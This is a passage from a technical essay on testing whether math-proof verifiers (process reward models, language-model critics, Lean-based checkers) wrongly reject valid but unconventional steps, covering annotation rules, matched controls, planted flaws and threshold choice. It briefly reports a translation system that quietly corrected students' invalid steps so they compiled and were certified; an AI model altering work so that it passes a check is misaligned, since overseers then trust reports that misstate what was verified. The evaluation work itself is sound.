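A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a theorem only if its kernel, a small checking program, confirms every inference in a formal proof. If the formal statement matches the written step, the step's validity is as close to certain as it can be in a test set. An error is most likely in the translation from the written step to the formal statement.

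Each step needs its own formal statement, because a proof of the final answer does not certify the steps in a written solution. If somebody gives Lean the whole problem from the earlier x³ − 2x + 1 example, it can confirm that the answer is 2 by the usual three-step route without checking any of the nine steps in the matrix solution. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that uses Lean to locate errors in written proofs, calls this a locality mismatch, because a proof that a implies c does not show that a implies b or that b implies c.

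A formal statement of the right step can still differ from the written one, for instance by dropping a hypothesis or swapping two quantifiers. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, tested ways of catching such differences on 2,183 pairs of written and formal statements. Checking only that the formal statement was well formed caught 41.2% of the mistranslations, and language-model judges caught 63.3%. Their own method derives test statements from the written text, some that should follow from it and some that should not, and checks in Lean which ones follow from the formal version. It caught 89.6% of the mistranslations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful translations.

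Mistranslation is a bigger problem for invalid steps. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' linear-algebra proofs into Lean. Experts found that the system changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as omitting a transpose so that the matrix dimensions did not match, and the system corrected it to make the statement compile. Lean can then certify the corrected version even though the student's step was invalid.

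Wang and colleagues guard against this by scoring how faithful each translation is and ignoring Lean's result when the score is too low. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, their system correctly identified the first faulty step, or the absence of one, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style proofs. When they relaxed the faithfulness requirement, the figure fell to 70.9%, slightly below the 72.3% that GPT-5.4 achieved without Lean.

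A failed attempt at a formal proof is weak evidence that a step is invalid. LeanSide marked 40 of 1,020 correct and faithfully translated steps as wrong, partly because its lemma library covered the expected solutions, so it could not prove some steps that used uncommon strategies. It also reported an error in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs. LeanSide uses fast, relatively weak models, and a stronger prover would probably do better, but this bias against uncommon strategies is the same one the test is meant to measure. A tester who dropped every step that Lean failed to confirm would lose some of the most useful items.

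Wang and colleagues use a better rule, treating a timeout as inconclusive and counting a claim as refuted only if the system verifies its negation or a counterexample. Experts can then review the inconclusive steps. Many steps may need this review, because a step is much harder to formalise if Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, lacks the relevant definitions. Wang and colleagues leave geometry and combinatorics to future work, but many of the new strategies Yang and colleagues collected came from combinatorics and probability.

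A formal proof may also reach the right conclusion for a different reason than the written step gives. Suppose step 3 of the matrix solution said that the eigenvalues of M are the roots of the equation because M is invertible. The conclusion is true and Lean can prove it, but the reason is wrong. *ProofFlow* (2025) reduces this risk by turning each written step into a separate lemma with only the premises that the step uses. *AIProver* (2026) has a checklist that also requires the formal proof to follow the written method, so citing a library theorem that already contains the result does not count. That requirement is worthwhile here because the test is about the technique.

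### Calculations, exhaustive checks and planning problems

A calculation is enough to check many steps. A computer algebra system can confirm that M³ − 2M + I equals 2I in the matrix solution. In the earlier problem about towers of eight cubes, a program can list all 3⁸ = 6,561 colourings and confirm that 3,489 of them have at least three red cubes, one of the numbers that inclusion–exclusion subtracts. Both checks take a fraction of a second, but they confirm only the results. Someone still has to check the argument for subtracting 3,489.

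Computer algebra can also overlook conditions. The Python library SymPy simplifies x/x to 1 without recording that x must not be zero, so it could miss a division by zero. Wang and colleagues use a SymPy checker only for numerical claims without variables, which avoids this problem but covers fewer steps.

A program can refute a general claim by checking a counterexample. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a separate Python program for each of 4,707 false conjectures. Each program tests whether a proposed counterexample satisfies every hypothesis and violates the conclusion, typically in about 0.13 seconds. One of the researchers reviewed 177 verdicts and disagreed with four, judging two of the 101 accepted counterexamples wrong and two of the 76 rejected ones valid. The programs rely on shortcuts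 that could fail on other examples, so their verdicts are weaker evidence than a full enumeration. Finding no counterexample proves the claim only if the search covered every case.

In planning problems, a program can decide the validity of every step. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used puzzles and transport tasks written in a formal language that specifies when each action is allowed. They generated nearly a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems, without needing graphics processors. Each action gets a reward:

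- 0 if it is not allowed
- 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable
- 0.5 if the best continuation has to return to an earlier state
- 0.75 if it is allowed but belongs to no optimal plan
- 1 if it belongs to an optimal plan

In a two-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, both discs must move from peg A to peg C without the large disc ever sitting on the small one. The shortest solution moves the small disc to B, the large disc to C, and the small disc to C. A longer solution moves the small disc to C and then to B, then continues in the same way. All four of its moves are allowed, but the first gets a reward of only 0.75 because it wastes time. A tester measuring an FNR should therefore use the rule about allowed actions and ignore the reward, which mixes validity with usefulness. Using only complete plans that reach the goal also avoids arguments about whether an allowed but hopeless move is valid.

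These labels are almost always correct, and a tester can measure exactly how rare a plan is in a pool of solutions. But a verifier may treat an unusual plan very differently from an unusual mathematical technique, so planning problems can supplement a mathematical test set but not replace it.

### Independent experts

For most written mathematics, the practical option is to have several experts read the solution. This is slow because faulty proofs can look correct. *Gödel Test* (2025), a study of GPT-5's attempts at easy conjectures in combinatorial optimisation, describes two incorrect proofs that seemed plausible, even convincing, until the researchers examined them in detail.

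Experts also make mistakes. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that human labels in one large collection of proofs are 90.4% accurate. If three experts each had that accuracy and erred independently, their majority verdict would be wrong about 2.6% of the time. But experts with similar training may be unfamiliar with the same techniques, so their errors on unconventional steps are unlikely to be independent. At least one of the experts judging a step should therefore have used its technique before.

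The experts should work separately and without knowing the verifier's verdict. An expert who knows that the verifier objected to step 7 will look harder at that step, and may adopt the objection or try to disprove it. For the same reason, the experts should not know that the tester chose the solution for being unusual. They should also review some flawed solutions, so that they can't assume everything is valid.

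### Whether a solution helps with similar problems

When nobody can directly determine whether a step is valid, an indirect test may provide some evidence. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a research-level problem with a candidate solution, then asked it to solve closely related problems whose answers they knew. A candidate scores well if it raises the model's success rate on the related problems. The idea is that a correct solution contains a method that also works on those problems.

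With GPT-OSS-120B, this score ranked a correct candidate above an incorrect one 79.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% when the same model judged the candidates directly. It also ranked solutions by human experts, which are often terse, above the average wrong solution in 82.9% of cases, compared with 48.6% for direct judging. This difference matters here because unconventional solutions from human sources may also be terse.

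The evidence is still much too weak to certify a solution, and it does not identify which step is wrong. The test also has two weaknesses that particularly affect unusual methods. A model that handles matrices poorly may gain nothing from a valid matrix solution, a problem that also affects Monte Carlo labels. A valid trick may also not work on the related problem. For example, the leftover-cube trick from the tower problem would score badly if the related problem left out two cubes.

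The method is expensive too. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each problem, including its related problems and reference solutions, and ran the model 64 times per candidate solution. On easier competition problems, the method did worse than direct judging, apparently because the model could often solve the related problem without help. It may be most useful for deciding which doubtful solutions experts should spend more time on.

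### Why another language model cannot settle it alone

A stronger language model would be a cheaper judge than a panel of experts, but it can accept invalid proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that GPT-OSS, a considerably weaker model, had written for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven of them. It still accepted flawed proofs when it was given a correct solution or when the verdict was a majority vote over five judgments.

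None of the 48 proofs was valid. GPT-5 correctly rejected 41 of them (85.4%) but certified the other seven. If those seven were labeled valid in a test set, a verifier that correctly rejected them would appear to be rejecting valid work. Newer models still have this problem. On Kong and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 often accepted invalid reasoning and often rejected valid reasoning, so a tester who used it as a filter would also lose valid steps.

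Stricter procedures can lead models to reject more valid proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had models judge each step separately and accept a proof only if every step passed. The accepted proofs were more often correct, but the models rejected many more valid ones.

Agreement between two models doesn't establish that a step is valid either, because both can make the same mistake. Petrov and colleagues checked their correctness filter against GPT-5.4 and inspected the 17 solutions on which the two disagreed. Inspecting only disagreements is a sensible way to save time, but it can't reveal errors that both models made. If the verifier under test is a language model, a judge with similar training may reject the same unusual steps, and those false negatives won't be counted.

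High agreement with human labels can also come from superficial cues. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise accepts it only if the proof contains a line of three hyphens. On one test set, this rule was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry and the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs used hyphens to separate sections.

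Language models can still help by drafting formal statements, searching for counterexamples and listing possible objections, as long as a proof checker or an expert makes the final decision on whether the step is valid.

### An annotation protocol

Annotators need written rules before they start, and four labels are enough for most steps.

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Valid | The step follows, with as much justification as the written standard requires |
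| Valid but thinly justified | The step follows, and the annotator has written out the missing argument |
| Invalid | The step does not follow, and the annotator has identified the error |
| Cannot decide | The annotator has recorded why neither verdict is possible |

Showing annotators the reference solution, as ProcessBench did, can help them notice a misread problem or a wrong intermediate value, but it may bias them against other routes. A compromise is to have annotators judge the solution first, then show them the reference and record any changes. Anyone who changes a verdict to "invalid" should have to name an error in the step itself, not just a difference from the reference.

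**Thin justification.** The rule on missing arguments may affect the false negative rate (FNR) more than any other. Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 rejections of valid proofs to excessive strictness. The model often rejected proofs for conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or unimportant choices of notation. If the annotators had been equally strict, they would have marked most of those proofs invalid, leaving almost no false negatives.

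A gap in the justification is often harmless. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), 193 of 200 gaps in model-written proofs could be filled. But the rules should limit how much an annotator can add to fill a gap, since almost any true statement can be derived from earlier steps in several pages. The limit could be three lines that use only earlier steps and standard facts at the level of the problem. An annotator who can't fill the gap within that limit should not use the "thinly justified" label.

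The tester can then calculate the FNR with and without the thinly justified steps. The tester can also insert the missing argument and run the verifier again. If the verifier now accepts the step, the gap probably caused the rejection. If it still rejects the step, the gap does not explain the rejection.

Other labelling schemes need adaptation. Kong and colleagues had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, which a small correction or extra justification can fix. Reading to the end helps because an early quibble may not affect the argument. But recoverable errors include real mistakes as well as omissions, and a step with a wrong sign is invalid even if the sign is easy to fix. LeanSide's experts judged steps against a course rubric and marked a valid step incorrect if it was more detailed than the matching rubric item. That may suit a course,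 but it would mislabel valid steps in a test of false rejection.

Some steps contain a faulty remark that the solution never uses. *LemmaBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, describes a proof in which step 3 asserts that one set lies inside another. This need not be true, but the rest of the proof doesn't depend on it. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the step. GPT-5 rejected the proof, although its response described the main argument as correct and the remark as unused. The objection to the remark was fair, but rejecting the whole proof was a mistake. Annotators can avoid the ambiguity by putting the remark in a separate step and labelling only that step invalid.

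Annotators should be able to label a step "cannot decide". Forcing a verdict on every step produces guesses, and an annotator who doesn't recognise a technique may well guess "invalid". The label should cover steps whose text has two reasonable readings with different verdicts, steps that cite a theorem the annotator can't find, and steps whose mathematics is outside the annotator's expertise. Annotators should record which reason applies, because another expert can resolve the last two cases but probably not the first. Ambiguity should be uncommon in clearly written solutions. LeanSide's experts found only four of 1,159 student steps too ambiguous to judge.

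### Disputed steps

Annotators will still disagree about some steps after exchanging reasons. Discarding these steps, as ProcessBench did, gives cleaner labels. Some exclusions are reasonable, such as the malformed proofs that Kong and colleagues removed because nobody could label them reliably. But experts may disagree about a well-written step because its technique is unfamiliar, and such steps are the most important ones for this test. Discarding them would probably lower the measured FNR, since the verifier is more likely to misjudge a step that confuses some experts.

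It is better to keep disputed steps and those that remain "cannot decide" in a separate group, and to report the FNR with and without that group. Suppose the annotators agree that 100 unconventional steps are valid, and the verifier rejects 10. Another 20 steps are disputed, and it rejects 12. The FNR is 10% without the disputed steps and 18.3% (22/120) if all of them count as valid.

Some of the disputed steps may be invalid, so the tester should also report the lowest and highest possible FNR. The FNR is lowest, at 10/108 or 9.3%, if the 12 rejected steps are invalid and the eight accepted ones are valid. It is highest, at 22/112 or 19.6%, if the 12 are valid and the eight are invalid. With a range this wide, having a specialist judge the 20 disputed steps may improve the estimate more than collecting another 100 easy ones.

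## Pairing each unconventional step with controls

If a verifier rejects 15% of the unconventional steps that experts have certified as valid, the unusual methods may not be the cause, because it might also reject 15% of the ordinary steps on the same problems. A low rate can also mislead, since a verifier that accepts every step has an FNR of 0%. Each problem therefore needs two controls, a standard counterpart that solves it by the usual route and a flawed counterpart that copies the unconventional solution but makes one step invalid.

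The Hard2Verify results showed that some real verifiers accept almost everything. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) also found that several kinds of PRM often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven language models judge whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. On average, the models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have affected it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. They also proved that neither rate limits the other. A simple average of the two rates gives the same score to a judge that never changes its verdict and to one that changes it after every edit. Evaluations of step-level verifiers should therefore report the FNR on unconventional steps together with the share of flawed counterparts that the verifier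 accepts.

### The standard counterpart

Using the same problem for both solutions controls for problem difficulty. The solutions can still differ in length, number of steps, notation, author and amount of justification, and any of these could cause a rejection.

**Length and number of steps.** *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) asked models to look for errors in real proofs, including unaltered ones where the expected answer was "no error". Accuracy on the unaltered proofs dropped sharply as they got longer. The dataset is noisy, so some of the reported errors may have been real. Still, length could explain part of any gap between the nine-step matrix solution and the usual three-step one.

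Shortening one solution and choosing a longer standard route for the other is better than padding the shorter one, because some PRMs may have learned to give redundant steps low scores. The matrix solution needs only seven steps if the last one cites the textbook fact that the eigenvalues of M³ − 2M + I are the values of x³ − 2x + 1 at the two roots. The standard solution can use the quadratic formula, if that route is common in the sampled solutions. It also takes seven steps, one to find the roots and three for each root to calculate x², x³ and x³ − 2x + 1.

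**Notation.** *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes a valid coordinate solution that mislabelled a point. ProofGrader treated all the later claims about angles and collinear points as unjustified and gave the solution too little credit. Someone counting rejections could easily have blamed the use of coordinates instead of the labelling mistake. The unconventional solution and its control should therefore use the same symbols where possible, and someone should check both for mistakes like this.

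The same model should write both the unconventional solution and its control, preferably a model from a different family than the verifier, because verifiers can treat work from their own model family differently. Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. If a person wrote the unconventional solution, one model can rewrite both solutions in the same style.

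**Justification.** Some grading rules are stricter about unusual methods. *RefGrader* (2025), an automated grader for competition proofs, gives no credit for an alternative main step unless the solution justifies all its substeps. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) had to fail proofs that cited theorems they could not immediately find online. Both rules are defensible, but a verifier that has learned a similar rule will reject an unusual solution for omitting details that it would allow a standard solution to omit. The two solutions should therefore omit about the same amount of detail. In the example, each relies on one textbook result without proving it.

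An exact match in length is sometimes impossible. For example, the leftover-cube solution to the tower problem is short because the idea is clever, and lengthening it would spoil the comparison. The tester can then use two standard counterparts, one shorter than the unconventional solution and one longer. If the verifier rejects the unconventional solutions more often than either kind of counterpart, length probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

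If only one counterpart is available, the tester can set a tolerance in advance, such as a 25% difference in the number of steps, and group the pairs that exceed it separately. Some differences are part of the method and should stay. For example, removing the word "eigenvalue" from a matrix solution would probably make it harder to follow.

### The flawed counterpart

In the seven-step matrix solution, step 6 shows that M³ − 2M + I = 2I. The two versions differ only in the last step.

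- Valid: "At each root, the value is an eigenvalue of 2I. Both eigenvalues are 2, so the value is 2."
- Flawed: "At each root, the value is the trace of 2I. The trace is 4, so the value is 4."

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The values of x³ − 2x + 1 at the two roots therefore sum to the trace of 2I, which is 4.

Both versions test knowledge of how the eigenvalues of the final matrix relate to the value the problem asks for. A wrong entry in M² would be a less useful flaw for the control, because a verifier could catch it by redoing the multiplication. Catching it would therefore not show that the verifier can judge the method.

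The trace version ends with the wrong answer, so a verifier that solves the problem by the usual route will get 2 and can reject the last step without following the matrix argument. Another flawed version avoids this by reaching the right answer for a bad reason: "The trace of 2I is 4, so the values at the two roots average 2, and each must be 2." Values of 1 and 3 would also average 2, so the stated reason does not support the conclusion. A test set should include both kinds of flaw, with separate results for each.

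The position of the flaw also matters, because Song and colleagues found that some PRMs caught errors more often when the errors came later in a solution. The flaw should therefore fall at different points in different items, but within each item it should fall at the same point in both methods. Ending the solution at the flaw is simplest, since the correctness of later steps would be unclear. The steps before the flaw are the same as in the valid version, so they should count only once towards the FNR.

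Planting errors in correct solutions is an established technique. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) built 48 olympiad solutions by adding errors to reference solutions, with each error meant to lower the grade by a certain number of points. Two annotators gave the same grade 58% of the time and grades within one point of each other 85% of the time. Annotators in a step-level test have an easier job because they only have to decide whether one step is valid.

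Evaluators who plant flaws as controls still have to check each one. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in research papers and audited 40 of these changes by hand. Of the 40, 33 were clearly errors, two were not errors, and five were ambiguous. If a planted flaw is harmless, a verifier that accepts it will be right but will look too lenient.

### Flaws that the style gives away

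A verifier can also reject a flawed step because of how it looks. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in the mathematics part of RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. The correct response always had its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

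Less obvious cues can remain after an attempt to remove them. RewardBench has a rule meant to stop longer responses from being favoured, but Chen and colleagues found that, with the rule in place, the shorter response was the correct one in 59.7% of pairs. A simple predictor that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, picked the preferred response in 62.4% of pairs.

The same kind of predictor scored only 54.7%, close to chance, on *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). That benchmark mostly used one model to write both the correct and incorrect responses, and it includes each response in three styles. A tester can run a similar check on the valid and flawed versions in a test set. If a predictor can tell them apart from length, punctuation and formatting alone, the flaws need rewriting.

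Some benchmarks, such as *FormalRewardBench* (2026), deliberately make flawed work look convincing. It includes incorrect formal proofs with comments that defend the mistake, and others with long, sophisticated-looking arguments. This is a good way to test whether style misleads a verifier, but in a matched pair the valid version would need to be written in the same style.

The same model should write the flaws for both methods, because some models write flaws that are harder to detect. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, errors written by GPT-5 were generally harder to identify than those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

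### Rewrites that preserve meaning

A verifier may handle matrices well but misjudge a particular solution because of its wording. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the mathematics, the tester needs a reworded version that makes the same claims in the same order and for the same reasons.

Renaming symbols is the safest change. *LGMT* (2026), which tests logical reasoning, replaces every occurrence of a symbol with one that does not already appear, so every inference stays intact. For example, the matrix M can be renamed A, but renaming it I would confuse it with the identity matrix. Renaming needs no expert review, but it changes very little of the wording.

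Free paraphrase changes more and goes wrong more often. For *JevBench* (2026), a model wrote 1,697 paraphrases, translations, negations and other rewrites, and models rejected 874 of them in two rounds of review. Chen and colleagues had people check 190 edits meant to preserve a claim's meaning, and kept only 96. One problem was filler such as "as is well known", which adds an assertion. In a proof, that phrase could turn a derived claim into an unsupported one.

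*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) checks that the original and the rewrite imply each other, because checking only that the original implies the rewrite would miss dropped content. A tester can run both checks on each step of a solution. Careful rewording can pass them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) inspected 100 pairs by hand and found that the reworded versions kept every value, claim and reasoning step.

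As with certifying steps, people should make the final decision about rewrites. Leaving it to a model could make the benchmark easier for language models. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports this problem for pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

### An audit of four answer checkers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) used rewritten answers to test four programs that compare a final answer with a reference answer. The audit started from 4,990 correct answers and applied 43 transformations. Some, such as adding a full stop after ½, could not change the mathematical meaning, so any rejection had to be a false negative. Others deliberately made the answer wrong. The programs produced 307,420 verdicts.

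The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle, so the percentages come from somewhat different sets of answers. The gap is still striking, especially because two of the checkers were configurations of the same library and disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs.

Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the library's default configuration. Another checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers and accepted the rest. It also accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000, because its tolerance grew with the size of the number. Testing it only on equivalent answers would not have revealed that error.

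Several parts of this design can also be used to test steps. A tester can make harmless changes whose effect is known in advance, include harmful ones to check whether the verifier is too lenient, and count missing verdicts separately from rejections. Trying an extra space or full stop first also takes little effort.

The checkers' acceptance rates do not carry over to step-level verifiers, because the checkers are programs that compare expressions, while the verifiers judge reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that rephrasing usually changed two PRMs' scores by less than 0.1, although the same PRMs caught inserted errors unevenly. A change that small can still reverse a verdict when the score is close to the threshold.

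Any equal expression can replace a final answer, but a replacement for a step must also follow from what came before. In the usual route, x³ = 2x + 1 is equivalent to x³ − 2x + 1 = 2, but replacing the first equation with the second skips part of the argument. A rewrite of a step must therefore preserve its justification as well as its claim.

### The finished test item

A complete item has eight versions, covering two methods, a valid and a flawed form of each method, and two wordings of each form. The table shows only the last step of each version, but the earlier steps also appear in both wordings.

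| Method | Version | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Valid | The second root also gives 2, so the value is 2. | Hence the value is 2, the second root giving 2 as well. |
| Standard | Flawed | The second root also gives 2, so the value is 2 + 2 = 4. | Hence the value is 2 + 2 = 4, the second root giving 2 as well. |
| Matrix | Valid | At each root, the value is an eigenvalue of 2I. Both eigenvalues are 2, so the value is 2. | Hence the value is 2, being at each root an eigenvalue of 2I, both of which are 2. |
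| Matrix | Flawed | At each root, the value is the trace of 2I. The trace is 4, so the value is 4. | Hence the value is 4, being at each root the trace of 2I, which is 4. |

Both flaws add the values at the two roots, but the matrix flaw is probably harder to spot because the trace hides the addition. It is hard to write flaws that are equally difficult to detect, so a lower detection rate for one method may partly reflect a subtler flaw.

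| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Valid matrix and valid standard, same wording | The effect of the method, plus any differences that matching missed |
| Valid matrix and flawed matrix, same wording | Whether the verifier can tell good uses of the method from bad ones |
| Valid standard and flawed standard, same wording | How well the verifier does this with a familiar method |
| Wording A and wording B, same method and version | The effect of wording |
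| The gap between methods in wording A and in wording B | Whether unfamiliar wording does more harm when the method is also unfamiliar |

Suppose that, over many such items in wording A, a verifier rejects 16% of the valid unconventional steps and 4% of the valid standard ones. The unconventional method appears to add 12 percentage points to the rejection rate. If the rates in wording B are 30% and 5%, the gap grows to 25 points, so part of the problem is the combination of unusual wording and an unusual method.

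The flawed versions help show whether a more lenient threshold would be useful. If the verifier rejects 60% of the flawed unconventional steps in wording A, it can often distinguish them from the valid ones, and a more lenient threshold might reduce the false rejections without accepting too many flawed steps. If it rejects only 18% of them, its verdict barely depends on whether the step is valid, so a more lenient threshold would mostly make it accept more valid and flawed steps alike.

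Preparing eight versions of each item is expensive. If the budget is too small, the flawed versions in wording B are the first to drop, because the remaining six are enough to separate the effect of method from that of wording on valid steps and to detect a verifier that accepts everything.

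## Running the test and calculating the rates

Several settings can change a verifier's FNR by more than the gap the test is meant to measure. The safest default is to copy the settings the verifier will run with in real use, including the prompt and the amount of reasoning, and to write them down before the first run. Each version of an item should go to the verifier in a separate call, because a critic that sees the valid and flawed versions together can find the flaw by comparing them.

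### All steps or only the first error

A PRM scores every step, but a critic can be prompted either to judge every step or to name only the first error. Calculating a step-level FNR requires a verdict on every step. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when asked to judge every step, and Pandit and colleagues suspect that this prompt makes a critic inspect each step more closely. Some weaker models did worse with it, so the researchers advise trying both prompts on each verifier.

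A strict step-by-step prompt can increase false rejections. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on expert-graded olympiad proofs with three different prompts. The prompt that demanded a strict check of each step made the models more likely to reject correct proofs, an error the paper calls a false positive. It caused the largest drop in balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR), which was 27.3% for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking step by step can miss how the overall proof resolves an apparent problem in one step. If so, valid but roundabout methods would be at risk of rejection, but the prompt was also stricter than the others, so the strictness alone may explain the drop.

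Prompts that ask for all verdicts can also turn one mistaken objection into several false negatives. Under the Hard2Verify prompt, the verifier must mark a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier error. If a critic wrongly rejects the first step of the nine-step matrix solution, which introduces M, it should then reject the other eight steps too, because they all depend on M, for a total of nine false negatives. The tester could tell the critic to assume that all earlier steps are correct, but then the test would no longer match normal use. It is simpler to keep the usual prompt and report both the step-level FNR and the solution-level rejection rate, which counts the nine rejections once.

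How a solution is divided into steps affects the step-level FNR but not the solution-level rejection rate. The test should use the annotators' division, with about one claim per step, and apply the same rule to both solutions in a pair. For a PRM, the step breaks should also match the format of its training data. For example, the PRMs in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* output a score at a special marker after each step, so moving a marker changes what the score covers.

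### Whether the verifier sees a reference solution

Reference solutions generally make graders more accurate. The ProofGrader study, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, gave OpenAI's o3 different supporting material and compared its 0-to-7 scores for competition proofs with experts' scores. A positive bias means o3 scored proofs higher than the experts did on average.

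| Material given to o3 | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

The effect on good proofs matters most for false rejection. o3 gave proofs that scored 5 to 7 an average of 0.8 points more when it had both documents than when it had neither. The documents therefore seem to help a grader recognise good work as well as catch bad work.

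The study did not report separate results for proofs that differed in approach from the reference, so the average could hide marks lost on those proofs. A language model wrote the marking schemes from the official solutions, and the experts who reviewed them noted that partial credit usually followed the official approach. The standard prompt instructed o3 to give credit for valid alternatives. When the researchers replaced it with a prompt to penalise any deviation from the scheme, o3's average bias went from −0.01 to −0.30.

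Part of the gain also came from using the same marking scheme as the human graders. With newly generated schemes, the average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote the scheme. A user who has only a reference solution, or a scheme of their own, can expect a smaller improvement.

If the verifier will have a reference in normal use, the tester should run it both with and without one. Suppose that without a reference it rejects 15% of valid standard solutions and 30% of valid unconventional ones, and with a reference it rejects 5% and 28%. Both rates fall, but the gap grows from 15 to 23 percentage points, which suggests that the reference mostly helps with solutions that resemble it. The reference should use the usual method but not be the standard counterpart itself, since the verifier could then accept the counterpart by matching the text.

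### Setting the threshold

A tester should choose a PRM's threshold using problems that are not in the test set. Trying 20 thresholds on the test set and keeping the best one will overestimate the verifier's performance, because some of that threshold's advantage is luck. The separate problems can have only ordinary solutions if users will also set the threshold on ordinary solutions. The tester should then apply the same threshold to every step, because in normal use nobody labels the unconventional steps.

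Results at a single threshold are incomplete, so the tester should also vary the threshold across its whole range and plot the FNR against the FPR, with one curve for standard steps and one for unconventional steps. The FPR comes from the flawed counterparts. The invented figures below show two PRMs that perform identically on standard steps. Each cell gives the FNR, then the FPR.

| Threshold | Standard steps, both PRMs | Unconventional steps, PRM A | Unconventional steps, PRM B |
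|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2%, 45% | 5%, 30% | 7%, 45% |
| 0.5 | 5%, 30% | 12%, 18% | 12%, 30% |
| 0.7 | 12%, 18% | 25%, 10% | 22%, 18% |

At a threshold of 0.5, both PRMs reject 12% of valid unconventional steps and 5% of valid standard ones. PRM A's curves for the two groups coincide, so it separates valid from invalid steps equally well in both. It gives all unconventional steps lower scores, and at a threshold of 0.3 it does exactly as well on them as it does on standard steps at 0.5. PRM B separates valid from invalid steps less well when they are unconventional. At an FPR of 30%, it rejects 12% of valid unconventional steps and 5% of valid standard ones, and no threshold removes that difference.

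Some rejections are also much closer calls than others. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* describes a PRM that outputs a second number, κ, alongside its score μ. The higher κ is, the more reliable the score should be, and the uncertainty is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

Suppose two valid steps score 0.6 against a threshold of 0.7, one with a κ of 5 and the other with a κ of 95. The first has a σ of 0.20, which puts its score half a σ below the threshold, while the second has a σ of 0.05, which puts its score two σ below. Counting the false rejections of each kind would help show whether the PRM rejects unusual valid steps with high or low uncertainty. However, this PRM was trained on Monte Carlo labels, so σ describes uncertainty about reaching the right answer and may be a poor guide to whether a step is valid.

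A critic has no threshold, but the tester can get a similar curve by running it several times and varying how many runs must accept. Naik and colleagues used 12 calls with eight different prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight calls did. On one dataset, this system, built on GPT-OSS-120B, rejected 14% of the correct proofs and accepted 14% of the flawed ones. If they had required ten acceptances, the system would have rejected at least as many correct proofs and accepted no more flawed ones.

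### How many verdicts to collect

A critic can accept a solution in one run and reject it in the next. Naik and colleagues asked for three verdicts on each proof and measured self-consistency, the share of proofs on which all three agreed. Qwen3.5-35B's self-consistency was 76.8% on one dataset. The larger proprietary models were more consistent, and so were models with more reasoning effort.

This figure also gives the chance that two runs disagree. If the verifier rejects a given proof with probability r, three independent runs all agree with probability 1 − 3r(1 − r), and two runs disagree with probability 2r(1 − r). The chance that two runs disagree is therefore two-thirds of the chance that three runs do not all agree. For Qwen3.5-35B, three runs did not all agree on 23.2% of proofs, so two runs would disagree on about 15%. A single run therefore does not reliably show which solutions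 the verifier rejects, although the overall rate is more stable.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for deciding how many runs are worthwhile. The variance of an average over n items with K runs each is

(V + W/K) / n

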